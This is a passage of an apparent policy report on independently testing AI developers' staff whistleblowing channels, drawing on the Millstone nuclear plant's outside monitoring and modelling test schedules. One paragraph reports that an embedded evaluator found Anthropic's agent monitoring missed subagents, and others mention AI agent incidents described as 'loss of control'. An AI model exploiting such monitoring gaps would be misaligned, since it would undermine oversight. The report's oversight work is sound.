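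Investigators may also put less effort into anonymous reports, which hotlines exist to collect. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members considered an allegation of financial wrongdoing by senior executives and decided what resources to give the investigation. The researchers concluded that such committees can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. The case was hypothetical, so the experiment can't show how often real committees do the same. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to read closed cases and check whether investigators interviewed the right people and examined the evidence.

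Soltes also could not learn how companies treat people who report, because he had invented the employees in his messages. Retaliation may come months later, as a poor performance review or a smaller share award, and the person may not connect it with the report. To detect it, a company has to follow real employees who report, with their consent, and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. This would still miss people who reported anonymously and whose identity a manager later guessed.

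## Millstone nuclear plant: outside monitoring of an employee concerns programme

Soltes's tests ended with each company's first reply, but outside monitors at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut could follow a safety concern to its outcome and see what happened to the person who raised it. In October 1996, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, ordered Millstone's owner to hire the monitors. They worked there from 1997 until the NRC lifted the order in March 1999.

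### How reporting failed

Northeast Utilities owned Millstone's three reactors and ran them through a subsidiary. Workers could take a safety concern to a manager, to the company's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program or to the NRC. According to an NRC investigation record, one employee worried about spent fuel told management in writing that its answers didn't satisfy him, then went to the programme and the NRC.

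Some workers were punished for speaking up. Northeast Utilities' *NU Response to Alleged Violation of 10 C.F.R. § 50.7* recounts NRC investigators' conclusion that managers harassed an engineer who had found that a safety system didn't work, hoping to influence his evaluation, and then passed him over for a vacancy. In another case, an electrical foreman lost his job with a Millstone contractor in 1987, and the plant's operator offered him a settlement that would have restricted his access to courts and government agencies. The Secretary of Labor held that merely offering those terms broke the law, and an appeals court agreed in *Connecticut Light Power Co. v. Secretary of the United States*, in an opinion by Judge Heaney. A statute therefore already protected nuclear workers in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements caused in 2024.

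In December 1995 the NRC set up a group to review about ten years of such cases. The group found a workplace that didn't tolerate dissent and had repeatedly discriminated against people who raised concerns. NRC (1996) reports that most of the concerns had little safety significance, but a few turned out to matter.

The group also found that the company had known about all of these problems. Reports in August 1991, May 1995 and January 1996 had described them, and the last concluded that the concerns programme didn't work. The audits had found the fault, but management didn't fix it. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tested its hotline every quarter but didn't act on the results.

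The review group also criticised the NRC. Some NRC staff had treated workers' allegations as a distraction from more important duties and had underreacted to claims of discrimination. Workers who went straight to the regulator could not count on a better response, and the staff who now run government portals for AI workers could easily make the same mistakes.

### What the order required

By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service, one after a planned refuelling shutdown and two because of technical faults. In June the NRC put Millstone in the category of plants that need the Commission's permission to restart. The October order had force because the owner couldn't sell power from Millstone until it had dealt with how it treated its staff.

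The NRC wanted what the nuclear industry calls a safety-conscious work environment, an expectation it had set out in a policy statement that May. Employees should feel free to raise concerns with management and the NRC without fear of retaliation, and the company should review those concerns promptly, rank them by their importance to safety, resolve them and tell employees the result. A hotline can help, but workers should also be able to tell their supervisors directly that something is wrong.

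The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) gave the owner 60 days to submit a plan for handling concerns and preventing discrimination, and 30 days to propose an independent organisation to oversee that plan. The organisation and its methods needed the NRC's approval. The order excluded from the oversight team anyone who had worked on the activities it would oversee, and gave the team unrestricted access to the site.

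The monitors had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly, so the company couldn't soften a finding before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation. Under the order, oversight would last until the company had shown by its performance that it had corrected the problems, with no fixed end date.

If a worker brought them a concern, the monitors first had to encourage the worker to take it to the company, and then to the NRC. They would pass it on themselves only if the worker refused both. They had to limit who knew the worker's name, but they couldn't withhold it from the NRC. This may have deterred workers who distrusted the regulator.

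### Little Harbor Consultants

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC interviewed each team member by telephone and required sworn statements that the firm and its people were financially independent of the owner. Team members had done similar work at two Texas nuclear plants, and one was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal. Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working at any Northeast Utilities site for 12 months after the order ended, to remove any incentive to write favourable reports in the hope of more business.

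*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes how Little Harbor monitored the programme. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing people from every work group. Interviewers asked whether people would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them. The monitors also read case files, watched staff take in new concerns, sat in on the meetings where staff closed cases, and investigated alleged retaliation themselves.

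Workers could also report faults in equipment or procedures through a separate system, whose staff graded each report by seriousness. To check this triage, Little Harbor reviewed 100 of the grades and questioned three. An AI developer could have an outsider check the grades on a sample of its incident reports, without submitting any invented reports.

The company had set four criteria for restarting a reactor:

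- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Managers dealt with those concerns effectively.
- The concerns programme resolved what managers couldn't.
- Managers found and fixed problem areas in the organisation.

Little Harbor judged progress on these using 12 signs of a strong safety culture. It gave each a colour, from red for a significant weakness to green for world class, with three shades of yellow between them. Red or the lowest yellow meant the plant wasn't ready.

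Little Harbor presented its findings at public meetings near the plant. By March 1998 it had made about 111 recommendations. By April the company had answered all but the four most recent. Little Harbor fully accepted 43 of the answers, accepted another 24 but wanted to keep watching them, and was still evaluating 40.

The NRC also inspected the monitor, Little Harbor Consultants. NRC's *Little Harbor Consultants, Inc. Oversight of NNECO Programs for Handling Employee Concerns* (1998) judged the monitor's work effective, but found that its first quarterly report had too little detail and that it hadn't properly tracked the company's answers to its recommendations. Little Harbor corrected both problems.

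### What the measures showed

The table gives some of the measures that Callan used to judge whether the plant was ready to restart.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations workers took to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Concerns the company received | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Company concerns substantiated by spring 1998 | 53 of the 96 | 109 of the 199 |
| Staff's rating of their managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
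| Parts of the organisation with known problems | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |
| Full-time staff in the concerns programme | 3 or 4 before the order | About 25 in April 1998 |

Concerns reported to the company doubled, and about 55% proved justified in both years. That looks more like growing trust than an increase in trivial complaints, though the extensive repair work on the reactors would also have given people more to report. Allegations to the NRC stayed high, and Millstone had more in 1997 than any other American nuclear site. Callan didn't treat this as a sign of failure, because managers were urging people to speak up and most were now taking their concerns to the company.

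Such counts also depend on whether workers fear for their jobs and how well they know the NRC's process, as NRC (1997) points out.

The fall from 33 problem areas to nine is less impressive than it looks, because the company had stopped counting any area where it caught the problem early and began to act on it. This may have been a sensible way to manage problems, but it changed what the figure measured, and Callan accepted that the figure might no longer be useful for tracking progress.

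Surveys can measure trust more directly, but the wording matters. On 6 August 1997 Little Harbor told the Commission that 100% of the workers it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objected the same day that the figure implied workers would take their concerns to the company. Travers (1997) confirmed for the NRC that it also included people who might go only to the regulator. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking "Would you report a serious safety concern?" without asking to whom.

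Little Harbor also reported in April 1998 that 88% of the people it contacted would use the concerns programme again. Like the Veterans Crisis Line's satisfaction survey, this figure leaves out people who never used the service.

### What a single visit would have missed

In early June 1997 Little Harbor reported on the design of the new concerns programme. It found the basics of a better system and some gaps in the manual, such as missing rules on staff qualifications. Its July report, on how the programme worked in practice, found that staff weren't following the manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in them. By December Little Harbor considered the programme effective. An auditor's verdict would have depended on the month, and an auditor who only read documents, as AIWI has to, would have missed July's findings.

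That same summer, while Little Harbor was collecting and presenting its reassuring survey results, two contract workers lost their jobs after criticising the manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. Little Harbor was still monitoring the plant, so it investigated the alleged retaliation and delivered a report on 12 September, whereas a one-off survey would have ended with the 100% figure. It gave the NRC a full version of the report and a redacted one for the public, according to the NRC's *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure* (1997). By contrast, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

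The company's own concerns programme investigated separately and also found retaliation, so Little Harbor wasn't the only safeguard that worked. But its staff knew that outsiders were reading their files, and we can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion without that scrutiny. The company reversed its actions against the two workers. The NRC also found retaliation in its own investigation, but it didn't propose a fine of $88,000 (NRC 1999) until March 1999, about 18 months after Little Harbor's report.

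This case and another that July, involving discipline in the training department, led the company to set up an Executive Review Board. The board examines any proposed reprimand, demotion or dismissal before it takes effect, a safeguard that no test report or survey would have provided. It asks whether the company might be punishing someone for raising a concern, and whether colleagues might see it that way.

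NRC inspectors caught smaller changes through repeat inspections. In August 1998 they found that the concerns programme and human resources shared information well. In October they found the cooperation inconsistent, and the two directors agreed to write guidance on what to share.

### Ending the oversight

Little Harbor judged all four criteria acceptable in April 1998 but noted that the company was devoting "an extraordinary level of resources" to the effort. The Commission authorised Unit 3 to restart in June and told its staff to end the outside oversight as soon as feasible.

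Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended lifting the order. His main evidence was that the company had kept up its performance for seven months with very little involvement from Little Harbor. Allegations to the NRC had fallen over the previous four or five months, survey results remained good, and Little Harbor said it would support the decision. However, Travers saw "some fragility" in the programmes, and the company was about to reorganise its management.

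NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four commissioners agreed to lift the order and Chairman Shirley Jackson dissented in part. The company had promised to keep paying for outside audits, and NRC staff were relying on those audits when they recommended lifting the order. Jackson therefore thought the NRC should make the audits compulsory until the reorganisation was over and the NRC had decided whether to restart Unit 2. Her argument was sound, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary audit when money is short. But the majority had seven months of good results and plans for further inspections.

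The company had to change its contract to keep using Little Harbor, because the contract barred the firm from further work. NRC staff didn't object, since they had found the firm suitably critical for 20 months. But the ban was meant to remove any reward for favourable reports, and it won't do that if monitors expect a client to waive it after they approve the client's performance.

### Whether the gains lasted

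The NRC announced the $88,000 fine on the day the Commission recorded its decision. In April 1999 it issued further notices of violation, including one over the demotion of two supervisors (NRC, 2024). The investigation numbers date from 1996 and 1997, so these cases show how long official findings take, not a decline after Little Harbor left.

In slides from an undated inspection, NRC inspectors said that Millstone's staff felt comfortable raising concerns and that the review board and an employee panel set up under the 1997 plan were still doing their jobs. They also said that planned changes would need managers' continued attention.

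After Dominion took over the plant, a contractor said the company had laid him off for raising safety issues and that others at Millstone didn't feel confident about speaking up. Benson's *Dominion says investigations did not substantiate contractor's claims* also quotes an official who saw no sign that the safety culture had degraded. One disputed layoff isn't enough evidence to tell whether the contractor was right about his colleagues.

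Dominion said in 2021 that it still had an employee concerns programme, as every American nuclear plant does (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). Minutes from Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC, 2022) record that the NRC had no concerns about the work environment in 2021. But the agency spent more than 8,700 hours inspecting the plant that year, roughly the working year of four or five people. The NRC never stopped monitoring Millstone, so we can't learn from this case whether a channel keeps working after outside monitoring ends.

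### What AI developers and states could copy

| Feature of the Millstone case | Who could copy it |
|---|---|
| Reactors stay shut until the company treats reporters properly | Nobody under present US law, since no agency licenses AI models |
| The regulator approves the monitor | A state, by passing a law |
| The monitor reports to the regulator and the company at the same time | A state by law, or a company by contract |
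| Repeated interviews with staff and reviews of case files | A company |
| A board checks dismissals before they take effect | A company |
| The monitor can't take other work from the company for a year | A company, or a state by law |

The first row matters most because Millstone's managers had ignored several reports before the NRC made restarting the reactors depend on fixing the problem. An AI developer that voluntarily hires monitors, as OpenAI did in its pilot with METR and Redwood, can also end the arrangement. It could make this harder by letting only its board dismiss the monitor, but it can't put itself under pressure comparable to having three reactors shut down. The fines in California's SB 53 are a much weaker incentive for companies of OpenAI's size.

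Little Harbor could also apply settled rules. Federal regulations forbade retaliation against nuclear workers, and NRC guidance treated internal safety complaints as protected activity. At a nuclear plant, the engineer who found copied weapons-test results would have been protected as soon as she told her manager about an equivalent safety problem. At an AI developer in California, her protection may depend on her job, and a monitor would first have to work out what the company had promised her.

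Illinois's yearly audits come closest to the Millstone arrangement, but the developer chooses the auditor without state approval. A state could give its auditors unrestricted access to the site and have them report directly to the attorney general. It might require this only after a court finds that a developer has retaliated, since a permanent team at every company would be hard to justify.

Interviews would need adapting for AI developers' small teams. At Millstone, Little Harbor could interview a few people from each work group without revealing who had said what. If a developer has only eight people testing for biological risks, publishing a grade for that team could expose the one person who complained.

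### The cost and the managers' responsibility

Little Harbor's fees don't appear to be public. Northeast Utilities also had to train its supervisors, stop work for an hour so that teams could discuss the changes, and pay about 25 people to run the concerns programme. These costs were probably small compared with those of the shutdown. The repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company, and it also paid a $2.1 million fine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017).

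A less visible drawback of outside monitoring is that managers may leave difficult staff problems to the monitors. The order guarded against this by having the monitors send workers back to the company first. Commissioner Greta Dicus favoured lifting the order for a related reason, that the company should have the chance to show its own commitment. But Millstone's managers had sole responsibility for the concerns programme in the years before 1996 and let it fail, so leaving them alone was hardly a better way to make them responsible.

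The NRC had Little Harbor scale back its monitoring before leaving, which was a reasonable compromise. If an AI developer's reply times lengthened or its staff survey results worsened during a similar period, the monitors would still be there to find out why.

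## How repeated independent testing would work

No AI developer appears to have an outsider who repeatedly tests its whistleblowing channel. A programme to do this would need four parts: test reports, measures of how real cases fare, confidential staff surveys, and follow-up on the careers of people who report concerns. Nobody has measured how quickly these channels stop working at AI companies, so any testing schedule has to start from assumed figures, which a developer should replace with its own measurements as results come in.

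### The four parts

| Part | How often | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Open checks monthly, covert reports quarterly | Dead links, unread inboxes, wrong routing, lost anonymity | Poor investigations, retaliation, distrust |
| Measures of real cases | All the time, with a sample of closed cases read twice a year | Slow replies, backlogs, conflicts of interest, weak investigations | Reports that never arrived or that nobody made |
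| Staff surveys | Yearly, and after a disputed dismissal | Distrust, ignorance of the channel, concerns people kept to themselves | Faults nobody has run into yet |
| Career follow-up | Yearly, for three years after each report | Lost pay, missed promotions, dismissals | Harm to people who reported anonymously |

Test reports can be open or covert. In an open check, someone loads the form and rings the hotline from a personal phone, then sends a message marked as a test. This deceives nobody and takes a few minutes. A covert report reads like a real one, and the case handler doesn't know it is invented. Before sending it, the tester writes down who should receive it, who must not see it, and when a person should reply, so that an answer from the wrong team isn't mistaken for a pass.

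Covert reports have to be rare. Testing a web form, a phone line and an email address every quarter would take 12 covert reports a year. If staff make eight real reports a year, the case handlers would see more invented reports than real ones. It would be better to send one covert report a quarter, by a different route each time, and use open checks in the months between.

Measuring how real cases are handled starts with a log of when each report arrived, when a person first replied, who handled it and when it closed. An independent reviewer then reads a sample of closed cases and judges whether the investigators spoke to the right people. Incident reports can also be compared with what developers' automated monitors catch when watching their AI agents. If the monitors caught 40 serious incidents in a year and staff separately reported ten of them, the staff channel picked up a quarter of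 those incidents. Its share of all incidents is probably lower, since both staff and monitors find the conspicuous ones more easily. Some of this data should already exist. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) mention in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI has compared its monitors with employees' reports and found that the monitors did better.

A survey should ask whether people would report a serious concern to the company and by which route, since Millstone's figures showed how misleading a vaguer question can be. It should also ask whether they noticed a safety problem in the past year and didn't report it, because no other part of the programme counts unreported problems. Small changes will be hard to interpret, especially if few people answer. If the share willing to report falls from 80% to 70%, the drop could well be chance with 100 randomly chosen respondents each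 year, but almost certainly isn't with 400.

Career follow-up has an even worse problem with small numbers. Suppose ten people made reports last year and 15% of comparable staff leave each year. Even without retaliation, there would be about a one in twenty chance that four or more of the ten would leave. A tester would have to combine data from several years or companies to detect a pattern of retaliation. In the meantime, the tester can read the file on each departure and ask the person why they left.

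### How long a fault lasts

Suppose a working channel has a 10% chance of breaking in any quarter. The chance that it goes a year without breaking is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and the chance that it goes two years is about 43%. A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the channel still works a year later.

Some faults lose only some of the reports people send. If a fault loses one report in five, the chance that four tests all get through is 0.8^4, or 41%, so four tests have a 59% chance of detecting the fault. Raising that chance above 95% requires 14 tests, which would take three and a half years at one a quarter. A company that suspects an intermittent fault should therefore send a batch of open checks at once.

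For a fault that stops the channel altogether, we can work out how long it goes unnoticed on average. Suppose someone tests the channel every T months and each test catches a break with probability s. A break is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 months later on average. It takes an average of 1/s tests to catch the fault, which means 1/s − 1 more after the first, each costing another T months. The mean delay is therefore:

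T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

| Tests every | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.5 months | 0.75 months | 0.5 months |
| Quarter | 4.5 months | 2.25 months | 1.5 months |
| Year | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |

Frequency matters more than accuracy here, because quarterly tests that each miss half of all breaks still find them sooner, on average, than perfect yearly tests. The channel would be out of order about 7% of the time with quarterly tests and about a quarter of the time with yearly ones. These figures use the assumed rate of breaks and an 80% chance that a test detects a break (s = 0.8), and they assume that the company repairs every fault as soon as a test finds it.

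But a mean delay of 2.25 months is too long for an engineer whose company will release a model in three weeks. The company should also test the channel about a month before each major release, when a lost report would do the most damage.

### What a quarter without reports means

The same approach can put a number on silence. Assume that a healthy channel receives an average of two reports a quarter and that they arrive independently of one another, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of a healthy channel receiving none is e^−2, or about 13.5%. A dead channel always receives none. If the board thought there was a 5% chance that the channel was dead before the quarter began, it should now think:

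0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.135) ≈ 28%

A second quarter without reports would raise the probability that the channel is broken from 28% to about 74%. If the company instead sent a test after the first quarter and it got through, the probability would fall to about 7%, again assuming that a test catches four breaks in five.

Silence is much weaker evidence of a failed channel where reports are rare. If a healthy channel receives only two reports a year, one empty quarter raises the 5% to just 8%. A small developer's safety channel is probably closer to this case, so test reports are more valuable there.

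### Where the assumptions fail

Case handlers may recognise the tests. They would then answer the invented reports promptly and neglect the real ones, so the results would overstate how well the channel works. Soltes had to make his messages less tidy so that handlers would not recognise them. Repeated testing adds to the risk, because a handler who has seen six tests from the same tester will learn the style.

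Tests may also keep missing the same fault. A value of 0.8 for s could mean that every test has an 80% chance of catching any break, or that the tests always catch four kinds of fault and never catch a fifth that is just as common. The formula is right only for the first case. In the second, quarterly tests would find most breaks in an average of six weeks and never find the rest. If the channel loses a fifth of reports, and those are all complaints about one executive, 14 tests about other people will pass without revealing the fault. Testers should vary the route, the subject, the time of day and the seniority of the person accused.

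Failures in the channel are likely to be more common after a reorganisation, a change of supplier or the departure of a case handler, so the company should test after each of these events without waiting for the next scheduled date.

Real reports also come in clusters. One skipped weapons test might prompt three engineers to file reports in the same week, and then none might arrive for months. If the two reports a quarter come from one event on average, a quarter with no reports raises the chance that the channel is dead from 5% to only about 13%.

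The 5% figure applies only to a channel that somebody checked recently. If a channel has a 10% chance of breaking each quarter, one that worked a year ago and hasn't been tested since has a 34% chance of being broken. A quarter with no reports would raise that to about 79%. A board that hears "no reports this quarter" should therefore ask when someone last tested the channel.

### Who could run the tests

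| Tester | Access | Independence | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff, systems and case files | Reports to the board | Works for the company it tests |
| Paid audit firm | Set by contract | A separate organisation | The company chooses and pays it |
| Embedded evaluator | An office and internal systems, within agreed limits | A separate organisation that may publish | Needs the company's permission to stay |
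| Outside nonprofit | Public channels and willing insiders | No contract with the company | May campaign on the issue |
| Regulator | Set by law | Doesn't need the company's consent | May receive the same reports it is testing for, or sue the company |

### Internal audit

Internal audit could start soonest. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have one. He relies on a common model of risk management with three lines, in which teams that make and sell products manage the risks directly, specialists such as compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal audit checks both.

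Under this model, compliance runs the hotline, so internal audit could test it without assessing its own work. Anthropic's arrangement lacks that separation because the same team runs and tests the hotline. Schuett argues more generally that internal auditors could find practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. He cites studies from other industries in which companies with internal audit had stronger controls and were better at preventing fraud. Most of this evidence is correlational, and none of it concerns safety reports at AI companies.

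He also accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot a bad practice. The last limit would matter a lot here, because an auditor trained in accounting would see that a report about a skipped weapons test had waited nine days but might not realise that the delay was dangerous.

If whistleblowers could also report to internal audit, as Schuett suggests, somebody else would have to test that part of the channel.

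### Paid auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

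The outsider must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text describes controls for monitoring models, for example to ensure that they don't hack into other systems. A company could reasonably count its internal incident channel as part of "detection", but the word less easily covers a hotline for staff who suspect that their managers are breaking a promise.

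Companies could close this gap themselves. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, but that the signatories will meet regularly to agree standards. They could agree that the outside assessment covers every channel through which staff report safety concerns. The results could go to the board committee, which under the accord already receives reports from the outside auditors and the company's own teams.

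Professional auditors know how to sample case files and document what they find, but they are vulnerable to commercial pressure. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to buy it. Illinois will forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but a firm can still lose next year's contract. The board committee could reduce that pressure by hiring the auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years and publishing its reasons if it ends the contract early.

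### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, because a company's systems change too quickly for the findings of a three-week visit to stay informative. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. They also discuss unannounced checks, which inspectors already use in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. Companies find it harder to prepare for them, but vetting the visitors and arranging their access takes time.

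They recommend that embedded assessments cover at least how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts what they can do, and whether its models behave as intended. This minimum doesn't include staff reporting channels. The closest item is a check on whether an alarm about an agent reaches a suitable reviewer in time to prevent harm. That check covers the triage of alarms rather than staff reports, but the same evaluator could examine both.

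In early assessments, testers with inside access found weaknesses in AI developers' systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and discovered that it wasn't monitoring subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. An employee of METR and one from Redwood later did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses. METR lists these and many other reviews of the two companies up to early November 2026, but no title mentions a staff reporting channel.

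Charnock and colleagues also report that Anthropic has sometimes changed the filters in its agent monitoring without checking whether they still caught as much. A company could similarly change its rules for sorting staff reports without sending a test report afterwards.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside reviewers ongoing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ widely.

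Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

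Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That would help a tester learn how the reporting channel works in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that conversations stay private. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has agreed.

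OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks, all of which concern models and the systems that monitor them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce gets six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

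The rules on talking to staff would make it very hard for Apollo to test a whistleblowing channel. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't tell Apollo in confidence that the hotline had ignored her. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

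Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. The rule makes some sense for assessing models, since employees can be mistaken and a log file may settle the matter. It is less suited to testing whether staff trust a channel, because what employees say is the evidence.

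Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on its models. A whistleblowing channel is one of those procedures, so the evaluators have a good reason to ask for it next time.

Even a generous agreement leaves the evaluator dependent on the company's goodwill. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the participating companies. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote acknowledged that companies could leave silently at any time. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed. American bank examiners in certain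 senior roles already have to wait a year.

Staff also need protection. Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, two days after its president signed the White House accord. The reason is disputed, but any developer that admits a tester should first tell its staff in writing what they may share and how.

### Nonprofits and regulators

A nonprofit could repeat the 2024 test of public flaw-report channels every quarter, but it could test an internal hotline only if the company or an insider gave it access. AIWI knows more than most outsiders about how these channels should work, and insiders already contact it for help. But a company may not want to show case files to an organisation that campaigns against its policies, and AIWI would have to leave anything an insider told it in confidence out of any published test.

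Regulators could demand access that nobody else can negotiate, if legislators gave them the power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. AI developers have no similar inspectors, and state officials have so far acted mainly after things went wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A lawsuit might uncover old records of staff reports, but it won't reveal a broken reporting form in time to help the staff who need it. A company may also be less candid with a tester from the office that could sue it.

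Government portals need tests too. Cal OES and the attorney general shouldn't be the only ones checking whether their own systems work, so a separate body such as the state auditor could send the test reports.

For now, the most practical arrangement is for internal audit to make the monthly open checks and for the board committee to hire an outsider for everything that depends on confidentiality or surprise. The outsider could be an audit firm working with an evaluator who understands model safety.

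### Objections to covert tests

Covert test reports deceive the people who handle them. A company can make this much fairer by telling all case handlers and staff that it occasionally sends invented reports, so that nobody has reason to feel singled out. It should use the results to fix the channel before considering discipline for any handler. Handlers who know about the tests might dismiss a real and alarming report as another one, so they must treat every report as real until the tester says otherwise. The tester should also give the board committee a sealed copy of each invented report before sending it to the channel, so that no manager can later claim that a neglected real report was a test.

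The second complaint is that covert tests take up investigators' time. If each covert report takes a handler six hours, four a year would take 24 hours, which a company of OpenAI's size can spare. A false alarm about a dangerous model would be far more disruptive if it delayed a release or pulled engineers off a real incident. The tester should therefore end the exercise once triage is complete, before anyone questions a colleague. One board member should know about the exercise in advance and be able to stop it at any hour. No invented report should reach Cal OES or the police as a genuine incident.

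Confidentiality is a more serious objection, though it applies less to the test reports than to the rest of the programme. Someone who reads closed cases may learn who complained about whom. The list of reporters whose careers the tester is following would probably be the most sensitive document in the company, so an outsider should hold it, include only people who have agreed, and delete the names when the follow-up ends. Testers should combine survey results for groups of fewer than ten people with those of a larger group. These precautions would not remove the risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Courts can also demand records. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Testers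 should explain these risks to people before they agree to take part.

Finally, managers may try to pass the test rather than keep the channel working. If they get credit for replying within two days, they can send every reporter a friendly message on the first day and then do nothing. Reading closed cases and asking reporters whether anyone dealt with their concern would expose this. Unpredictable test dates also help. Testing on a random day in each quarter instead of a fixed date raises the average delay in finding a break only from 2.25 months to about 2.45, or roughly six days. Testing at completely random times, averaging once a quarter, would raise it to 3.75 months because there would sometimes be long gaps between tests.

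### What to publish

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could correct errors and remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. The same rules would suit a reporting channel, with a yearly report for the surveys and career data. Each report should include:

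- the date and result of every test since the last report, by route
- the typical and the longest time before a person replied, for tests and real reports separately
- the number of safety reports, in a broad range such as "one to five" if there are few
- the survey questions, the response rate and the results for the whole company
- anything the tester asked to see and didn't get
- who chose the tester, who paid, and what other work the tester does for the company

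The text of covert reports should stay private so that handlers don't learn to recognise them. The tester should publish career results only when it can combine enough cases to protect the people in them. If there are too few, it should state that it has no usable figure, since readers could mistake a blank for good news.

The number of real reports shouldn't become a target to raise or lower. A rise could mean that staff have more problems to report or that they trust the channel more, and the survey is a better guide to which is true.

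### After a failed test

The first step after a failed test is to find out which real reports were lost. If the web form passed in March and failed in June, anyone who used it in between may still be waiting for an answer. The company should write to all staff the same day, give the dates and the route affected, and ask anyone who used that route in that period to resend their report by another route that someone has just checked. The notice should also go to former staff and contractors who could use the form. If a release is due, the board committee should hold it until the safety teams have had a chance to reply.

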